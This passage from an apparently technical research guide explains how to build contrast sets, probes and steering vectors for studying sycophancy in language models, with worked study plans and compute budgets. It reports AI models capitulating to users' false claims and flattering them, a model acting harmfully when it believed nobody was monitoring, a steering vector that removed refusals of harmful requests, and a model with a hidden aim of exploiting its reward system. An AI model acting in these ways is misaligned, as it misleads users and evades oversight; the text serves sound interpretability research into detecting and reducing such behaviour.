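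| Praising the user | The model calls a professor brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 | The model praises work that deserves it |
| Deferring on opinions | The model prefers cats with one user and dogs with another | The model tells both users that it prefers cats, and one of them agrees |

Models correct a wrong answer after an objection less often than one might hope. In the two small models where Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a capitulation direction and found none, objections overturned over 40% of correct answers, but the same objections corrected only 13 to 14% of wrong ones. The most effective objection also depended on the model. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 50% of Qwen's correct answers and 38% of Llama's, while an emotional appeal changed 38% of Qwen's and 52% of Llama's. A contrast set should therefore include several kinds of objection.

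### Why the contrast set needs true claims

Suppose a researcher collects only false claims, and subtracts activations where the model corrected the user from activations where it agreed. Let a be what agreeing adds to the activation, w what giving a wrong answer adds, s what deferring to the user adds, and m everything else. The mean difference is then

(m + a + w + s) − m = a + w + s

Steering against this vector could reduce sycophancy simply by making the model disagree more often, including with users who are right. If the researcher instead subtracts cases where the model agrees with a true claim, the agreement cancels:

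(m + a + w + s) − (m + a) = w + s

The resulting vector still includes whatever features accompany falsehood. Researchers should therefore also test it on wrong answers the model gives when no user has expressed a view, and on false claims the model corrects. If these score as highly on the vector as sycophantic answers do, the vector doesn't specifically represent deference.

### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

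In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) took simple arithmetic and factual questions and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. They kept only questions the model answered reliably, meaning that at least 80% of 50 sampled answers to a neutral prompt were correct and the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as likely as any other. For each of the three behaviours, they then computed the difference in means between examples of that behaviour and all other examples.

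In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement fell from 0.99 in early layers to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Steering mostly changed only the intended behaviour. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Vector | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
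|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The agreement results don't require a dedicated sycophancy feature. Suppose the model represents only agreement, a, and wrongness, w, at right angles to each other. If all four combinations of true or false claim and agreement or disagreement are equally common, the mean differences are

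sycophantic agreement: ⅔(a + w)

genuine agreement: ⅔(a − w)

and their cosine is (‖a‖² − ‖w‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖w‖²). This is near 1 in early layers, if the model hasn't yet worked out whether the answer is wrong, and falls to 0 once w is as long as a. Steering would look selective too. Adding a + w pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. With a false claim, both pushes favour agreement, but with a true claim they work against each other, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

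Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Their evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger, because this explanation doesn't apply to it.

The effects were also much smaller on harder questions. When users suggested common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, Qwen3-30B agreed 49.8% of the time. Strong steering in the two directions changed this only to 45.3% and 52.7%.

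### What steering does to true agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Agreeing with both sides is probably sycophancy, but agreeing with only one may reflect a stable view. For example, Llama agreed in 90% of trials that books are better than movies, and it usually rejected the reverse claim.

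The steering vector was the model's average activation before disagreeing minus its average before agreeing. On the seven topics where the model tended to agree with both sides, steering cut agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. (Another tally in the paper gives 20%.) A test using only false claims would have missed this side effect.

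The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement. Buchan found the main directions of variation for each kind and compared the subspaces they span. Most of the principal angles were between 65 and 89 degrees, and the subspaces overlapped about half as much as those from random splits of the same data. But the steering direction lay about equally in both, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so the geometry doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much more than the other kind.

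The model may simply have been more confident about the facts. Buchan argues that starting rates can't explain the difference, because both were above 90%, but near 100%, small differences in rate can correspond to large differences in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing). If steering lowers the log-odds by the same amount for every statement, then steering that reduces agreement from 93% to 10% would also reduce it from 99% to 45%, but only from 99.99% to 99%. With 20 samples per statement, 99% and 99.99% look the same. Measuring the log-odds directly would test this explanation.

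The sycophancy also depended on a prompt that told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time without steering. Steering less strongly with the same vector under the neutral prompt lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the friendly prompt. A vector can therefore do more harm in conversations with little sycophancy to remove.

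### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tests whether giving in on facts and giving in on opinions use the same direction. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user objects. The model under study wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 judged whether it gave in. The final data had 500 examples of each outcome for facts and the same number for opinions.

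| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the factual probe on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Steering followed the same pattern. In Gemma, each vector changed either behaviour by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of steering strengths. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19.

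This is good evidence that transfer depends on the model, but weaker evidence about why. The user was never right in the factual conversations, so Gemma's shared direction could be one for agreement in general. In Llama, the low transfer might come from differences in the replies' wording, since word counts detected sycophancy nearly as well as the probes did. A single direction can detect both kinds in Llama, since a probe trained on both together reached 0.92 on each.

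Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama more by steering with two vectors, whose strengths they chose separately, than with one combined vector. The lowest sycophancy rate they could reach without spoiling the replies was 9% instead of 11% for facts, and 7% instead of 14% for opinions. Some of this gain may come from having more combinations of strengths to choose from.

### Steering attention heads

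The attention part of each layer consists of several heads. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared steering in these heads with steering elsewhere. They asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA and then expressed doubt about the answers. Probes for whether the model gave in reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma's residual stream and 97.3% on its MLP outputs. Steering with the probes' weights gave the following rates of changing a correct answer to a wrong one:

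| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe directions in selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, about half of which each model first answered correctly. If that is the test set, Gemma improved from 35 of 86 answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Llama improved from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is clearly larger than the effect of random directions.

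The result doesn't rule out steering the residual stream, because probe weights often steer badly and Vennemeyer and colleagues changed sycophancy there with mean differences. The probe with 99.6% accuracy may also be detecting apologies. In the paper's example, the two conversations are identical until the model's second reply, so a probe can only distinguish them using that reply, and a model that gives in often apologises. Aamir and Bin Adil read the activation before the reply and found almost no signal.

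Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with a known truthfulness direction and found an average cosine similarity of only −0.22 across heads. Steering towards truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning correct answers. Resistance to pushback is therefore at least partly separate from accuracy.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to find attention heads that carry the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion reached the last prompt token around layer 12, and the model began retrieving its answer at layer 17. As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options in a prompt with no opinion, which changes the correct letter without any sycophancy. Patching the early heads had little effect in this control, so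 they seem to carry the opinion rather than the answer. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as an automated way to find directions for traits such as sycophancy. In the original method, as Kocielnik and colleagues describe it, a language model takes a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage it, a scoring guide, and forty questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers each of the twenty building questions ten times under each prompt, giving 1,000 answers for each kind of prompt. A judge removes answers that don't match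 their prompt. For example, *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The researcher then averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and takes the difference between the two groups' means.

The recipe needs no hand-written pairs, and the judge ensures that the model showed the trait. But a model told to be sycophantic may agree, flatter and defer at once, so the vector can mix several behaviours. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) deliberately mixes in agreement by adding phrases such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree" to its contrast replies. The resulting vector steered capitulation better than two built without such phrases. Researchers using either method should check what the vector does when the user is right.

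*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for sycophancy and other traits after as little as 0.22% of a model's pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't mean that a vector will fail to steer.

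### Ready-made roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to build vectors for 275 roles, with 1,200 answers per role. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some of these vectors could reduce sycophancy, although they weren't built for that purpose. It subtracted the model's default assistant vector from the vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, and compared the resulting vectors with a contrastive vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion, each asked with the answer options in both orders.

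| Measure | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds of agreeing, purpose-built vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Change in log-odds of agreeing, average of the three roles | −0.60 | −1.93 |
| Roles' share of the purpose-built effect | 68% | 98% |
| Change in agreement rate, purpose-built vector | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
| Change in agreement rate, average of the three roles | −9.2 points | −13.0 points |
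| Roles' share of the purpose-built effect | 103% | 62% |

The paper's headline figures of 68% and 98% come from the log-odds. Measured by agreement rates, the roles do better in Gemma than in Qwen, so neither pair of figures is strong evidence by itself.

Much of the effect in Qwen may also be general disruption. Random vectors lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.76 when added at the roles' strength and by 1.10 when subtracted. Two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced agreement in Gemma when added but in Qwen when subtracted, even though subtracting a contrarian role should, if anything, make a model more agreeable. In Gemma, random vectors lowered the log-odds by only 0.15, and all three critical roles lowered them clearly more.

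Kelkar and colleagues tested Qwen's accuracy on eight true and eight false factual claims. The model gave the correct fact all 16 times without steering, and did the same with the Skeptic, Judge and purpose-built vectors. With Devil's Advocate, it gave 13 correct answers and three unclear ones. An earlier keyword-based score had missed correct answers, giving the purpose-built vector only 9 out of 16, against 14 for Judge and 13 for Skeptic. Regrading removed the apparent advantage of Judge and Skeptic.

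These results are encouraging, but eight correct answers to eight true claims are compatible with an error rate of up to 31%. The claims were also simple, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and a model may keep affirming simple claims even when steering pushes it towards disagreement.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how sycophancy is defined probably explain the most. Genadi and colleagues studied users who express doubt without naming another answer, while Vennemeyer and colleagues studied users who state a specific claim. Chen and colleagues found different attention heads for the two situations in the same models, so we shouldn't expect one direction or location to account for both.

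Findings that locate sycophancy in different parts of a model conflict less than they seem to. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traces it to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven models, while other work points to attention heads. But heads write to the residual stream, and MLPs read from it and write back, so the same signal can pass through all three. A successful intervention in one place therefore doesn't show that the others are unimportant. A fairer test would steer with mean differences in both the heads and the residual stream, on the same behaviour and with equal side effects.

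Model size may matter, but the evidence is limited. The failed search for a capitulation direction used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' study, the vector for sycophantic agreement had an average effect of 10.4 points in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16.6 points in the 30-billion-parameter one. But the failed search also targeted a different behaviour and used activations from an earlier token, so size is only one possible reason for the null result.

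Validation accounts for some of the remaining differences. The failed capitulation direction and Buchan's steering vector would both have looked successful under weaker tests.

### A worked study plan

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a direction in an 8-billion-parameter model makes it agree with false factual claims specifically, rather than with claims in general. The researcher finds 500 questions that the model reliably answers correctly and asks each one in three versions, one neutral, one with a true claim from the user and one with a false claim. If the model accepts 30% of the false claims, there are 150 sycophantic answers and 350 honest corrections. The researcher then keeps all versions of a question together and uses 200 questions to find the direction, 100 to choose the layer and steering strength, and 200 for the final test.

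| Step | Method | Result that stops or narrows the study |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the behaviour | Neutral, true-claim and false-claim prompts, with a judge reading the final answer | The model accepts fewer than about 10% of false claims, which leaves too few examples |
| Detect it before the reply | Logistic probe and mean difference at the last prompt token | AUROC on held-out questions is no better than with shuffled labels or a text-only classifier, so there is no evidence of an early signal |
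| Separate it from agreement and error | The same detectors on replies, including true agreement and wrong answers with no user opinion | These cases score as high as sycophantic answers |
| Steer | Mean difference, added and subtracted, against random and shuffled-label vectors | The swing is no larger than the controls' swings, or agreement with true claims changes just as much in log-odds |
| Test whether the model relies on it | Ablation that resets readings to their average on honest corrections | Sycophancy continues as before, as it did in some earlier removal tests |
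| Test other behaviours | The same vector on pushback, on both sides of opinions and on praise, with cosine similarity to vectors built for each | The vector doesn't affect them, so the claim covers only false factual claims |
| Compare with a prompt | A system prompt asking the model to correct mistakes | The prompt works as well, so there is no practical reason to steer |

The steering step needs the most care, because success rates alone can hide a general shift towards disagreement. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of agreeing by 2.0 for false claims and 1.8 for true ones. Agreement with false claims would fall from 30% to about 5%, while agreement with true claims might fall only from 99.9% to 99.4%. In a test with 200 true claims, the researcher would expect about one new error and could easily see none. The vector would then look highly specific to false claims, even though it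 lowered the log-odds almost as much for true ones.

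## Working with little data, compute and time

A researcher with one graphics card and a few days can carry out most of a study like the sycophancy plan above, as long as the quick experiments come first. Saving activations and computing directions takes minutes, while generating and judging steered text can take days. Many of the failures also show up in the quick experiments, so a direction should pass those before anyone steers with it.

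### What to run first

The costs below are for 500 labelled texts of about 200 tokens each and an 8-billion-parameter model. The cut-offs are rules of thumb.

| Step | Rough cost | Go on if |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on word counts and length | Seconds, no graphics card | Its AUROC is below about 0.9 |
| Run the model once and save activations at five layers | About a minute | A probe can read an easy concept from the saved activations |
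| Compute the mean difference and fit a probe at each layer | Minutes | The AUROC on held-out questions beats shuffled labels and the text classifier |
| Compare saved vectors by cosine similarity | Seconds | Directions from two halves of the data have a cosine of about 0.5 or more |
| Steering pilot | 300 responses | Some strength changes the behaviour more than the controls do and leaves the text readable |
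| Full steering test | About 2,000 responses | The effect holds on new prompts |
| Ablation | About 600 responses | This is the last step |

If word counts alone reach an AUROC of 0.97, the researcher should rewrite the texts, because no probe could then show much beyond wording.

The model computes every layer to produce its output, so saving activations from all of them adds little compute. Testing five layers, spread from about a third to four-fifths of the way through the model, is usually enough, and testing fewer layers reduces the chance of picking one that scores well by luck. With 250 independent texts in each group, the best of five useless detectors would exceed an AUROC of 0.56 only about 5% of the time.

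A failed probe is enough reason to end a study of detection, at least for the token and layers tested. It is a weaker reason to give up on steering, because some directions can steer a model even though they don't work for detection, and a steering pilot takes little enough compute to run anyway.

A low cosine between the two halves means that the direction is mostly noise. The squared length of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so raising the cosine from 0.2 to 0.5 takes about four times as many examples. The same saved activations can be used to measure agreement among pairs and separation between groups, which predicted how well behaviours could be steered in Braun's tests. If both are low, it is better to improve the pairs before generating any text.

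### A worked budget

Saving one token per text takes very little space:

500 texts × 5 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 20 MB

Saving the activations for all 200 tokens of each text takes about 4 GB, which still fits on a laptop. Fitting a probe on 500 activations usually takes a few seconds, and a mean difference is a single subtraction.

Steering takes more compute because each combination of strength, prompt and direction needs its own generation. A sweep over 14 strengths, 50 prompts and 3 directions takes 14 × 50 × 3 = 2,100 generations. A pilot with 5 strengths, 20 prompts and the same 3 directions takes 300.

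Generating text is also slow. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to generate new text one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each, so a GPU that reads 1,000 GB per second can generate at most about 62 tokens per second for a single prompt.

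| Task | Tokens | Time, one response at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Read 500 texts of 200 tokens | 100,000 | About half a minute |
| Pilot, 128 tokens per response | 38,400 | 10 minutes |
| Full sweep, 128 tokens per response | 268,800 | 72 minutes |
| Full sweep, 5,000 tokens of reasoning per response | 10.5 million | 47 hours |

If the GPU has enough memory, generating responses to 20 prompts together can cut the last three times above by a factor of nearly 20, because the GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch at each step. Even then, a study of a reasoning model has to use a much smaller sweep than a study of short answers.

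Judging the responses also costs money. Wu and colleagues asked for three ratings of each response, so 2,100 responses would take 6,300 calls to the judge. They used GPT-4o-mini, at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. If each call reads 500 tokens and writes 100, the total is about 85 cents, or about $43 with a judge 50 times as expensive. The researcher's time is often a bigger constraint than money, since checking 200 verdicts by hand at a minute each takes more than three hours. It helps to check 20 verdicts before judging the rest, and to save every response so that none has to be generated again if the judge is faulty.

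For behaviours that show up in the first word of the answer, such as yes or no, one can measure the log-odds of the two words in a single pass, without generating text. This is a good way to choose the layer and strength, but the final test still needs free text, because multiple-choice results often don't hold there.

The pilot's five strengths can be zero, two positive values and two negative values. Wu and colleagues set each strength as a multiple of the direction's largest reading on their detection texts, so the same multiples can be used at different layers. The pilot is too small to show that a direction works. With 20 prompts per strength, the difference between positive and negative steering has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so finding no difference rules out only a large effect.

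The full sweep is also a poor use of 2,100 generations, because it allows only two control directions. Once the pilot has set the steering strength, the researcher can instead test the real direction and 19 shuffled-label directions, forwards and backwards, on 50 prompts. That takes 2 × 50 × 20 = 2,000 generations. Ablation on 200 prompts then takes 600 more, because each prompt is run once unchanged, once with the direction removed and once with an unrelated concept's direction removed.

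### Few labels or none

Synthetic examples rarely cost enough to rule them out. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, or about $0.008 for the 144 examples of one concept. They trained ReFT-r1, their method for detecting and steering with one vector, on 6 to 144 examples. Its scores mostly rose with more data and then levelled off.

Synthetic data matches real text less closely, and a direction derived from it may partly represent the style of the model that generated the data. A researcher with 40 real labelled examples should therefore train on synthetic examples and keep all 40 real ones for testing. Forty examples are enough to show that a detector fails completely, but too few to rank two good ones.

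Some concepts already have a published direction. Besides the persona vectors, Wu and colleagues released mean differences and ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts in Gemma-2 models. They also fine-tuned a model to turn a written description into a vector. On new concepts in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the generated vectors detected concepts about as well as ordinary ReFT-r1 vectors (AUROC 0.965 against 0.966) but steered less well (0.466 against 0.630).

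Researchers with only a single example can optimise a vector on it by gradient descent, as Dunefsky and Cohan did. One of their experiments used a model that chose harmful actions when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. They trained each vector on one prompt where the model behaved harmlessly. Adding the best vector turned 93% of harmless choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83% of harmful choices into harmless ones. These figures are optimistic because they come from whichever of several vectors did best on the test set.

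The results depended heavily on the choice of example. For refusal in Gemma-2-2B, the best of 24 vectors made the model comply with 96.9% of harmful requests, but only three of the 24 got above 70%. The method reduces the number of training examples needed but still requires validation examples to find a vector that works. Vectors from different examples also had very low cosine similarity, so they are not useful for comparing concepts.

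#### Using the model's own neurons

A researcher with no labels can search the neurons in the model's MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so the activation can serve as a detector and the vector as a steering vector without any training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but they did worse than trained classifiers. Their vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

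Both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output matter. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in text about the Gospel writer and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of what activates it omits the name. Such a neuron is a poor detector for either topic but has a clear effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

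In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a signal, so it can be positive or negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that strong positive and strong negative activations respond to nearly perpendicular input directions and add opposite vectors to the output. It treats each neuron as two features, and anyone reading a neuron's top passages should also sort them by sign.

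Finding candidate neurons is becoming easier. In *"Neuron"pedia and ICA Lens* (2026), the website Neuronpedia announced data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also offer an atlas of neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), and find that the neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely.

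Choosing neurons by their scores on a few labelled texts is risky, because a model has so many neurons that some will score perfectly by chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. With five positive and five negative texts, a neuron unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every positive text above every negative one, so about 1,800 neurons would do so by chance. It is safer to choose neurons by their descriptions and use the labelled texts only to test them.

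#### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Researchers can also study what fine-tuning did to a model without labels, by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same random text and subtracting their activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the difference on the first few tokens reveals the subject of narrow fine-tuning, and that steering with it produces text like the training data. Researchers can't use this method to look for a concept they choose. The finding is also a reason for caution with model organisms, because a detector that works on one may be picking up a general trace of its training rather than the hidden behaviour.

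### Which model to use

All four methods need access to activations, so they can't be used on models that a researcher can reach only through a text interface. For open models, the limit is memory. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one 24 GB GPU, while one with 70 billion needs about 140 GB. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces this to about 35 GB but also changes the activations, so the researcher should compute and test directions in the same rounded model.

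Results from a small model can be misleading about a larger one. At the earlier of the two layers in Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 on steering and prompting scored 0.698, so steering seemed nearly as good as prompting. In Gemma-2-9B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and prompting scored 1.075. A method that fails on a small model may also work on a larger one. Steering a model to mention a cue worked reliably in Gemma-3 12B but not in the two smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Lie detectors also generally worked better on more capable models.

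Directions can partly transfer between models in the same family. Wu and colleagues fitted a map between the two Gemma-2 models using vectors for thousands of concepts. Vectors moved from the smaller to the larger model achieved 86% of the steering score of vectors trained on the larger model, and were slightly better at detecting concepts. This is evidence that the two models organise concepts similarly. Transferring vectors makes little sense as a way to save work, because computing a new direction takes only 144 synthetic examples, less than a cent and one pass through the model.

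Remote access makes larger models practical. NNsight is a Python library for reading and editing activations, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run NNsight code on large open models that it hosts. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced a collaboration between NDIF and Neuronpedia. A good plan is to work out the contrast set and the code on a small model, then repeat the steps that need little compute on a large one. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 500 activations at five layers take up only 41 MB, so researchers can do all the fitting on their own computers. Steering can wait until the large model has passed the same checks as the small one.

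### When another tool fits better

If only the outcome matters, prompting is worth trying first because it beat every steering method in AxBench. A fair test takes more effort than writing a bare instruction. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, with worked examples where they helped.

Having a language model read the text is likewise the easiest way to label a few hundred outputs. A probe makes more sense when the model is already running and there are many texts, or when the text may not show what the researcher is looking for. That last case is becoming more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6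 Sol.

Probes and contrast sets also require a researcher to know what to look for. If the concept isn't known in advance, a sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates. It learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, so that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions. Training one takes a lot of compute, so this is realistic mainly for models with a published dictionary, such as the Gemma family. On AxBench, sparse autoencoders can steer nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning if labelled examples guide the choice of features, but they then lose the advantage of not needing labels. Looking at neurons first takes less compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many features in transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that imitates an MLP layer, are effectively single neurons.

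Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

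One of their cases shows how this helps when researchers don't know what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the reply began, in one case before any obvious cue in the prompt, as if the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Researchers would probably not have thought to build a contrast set for the idea that the user is a native Russian speaker beforehand.

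Training such a pair for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. A researcher with one GPU would have to use the trained versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing one activation from each of 500 texts takes 250,000 tokens, nearly as many as the full steering sweep. It is better to describe a few dozen activations around the point where the behaviour appears.

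The descriptions often contain false details. One, for a text on Korean history, named a historical source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The choice of layer can also affect what the descriptions mention. In a model with a hidden aim of exploiting errors in its reward system, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned that system, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

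An edited description can supply a steering vector without labels. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished rhyme, converted both versions back to activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. For a researcher on a small budget, the descriptions are most useful for choosing a concept. A theme that recurs across neighbouring tokens is a good candidate for a contrast set, and the researcher can then use the steps that need few resources to test whether it is real.
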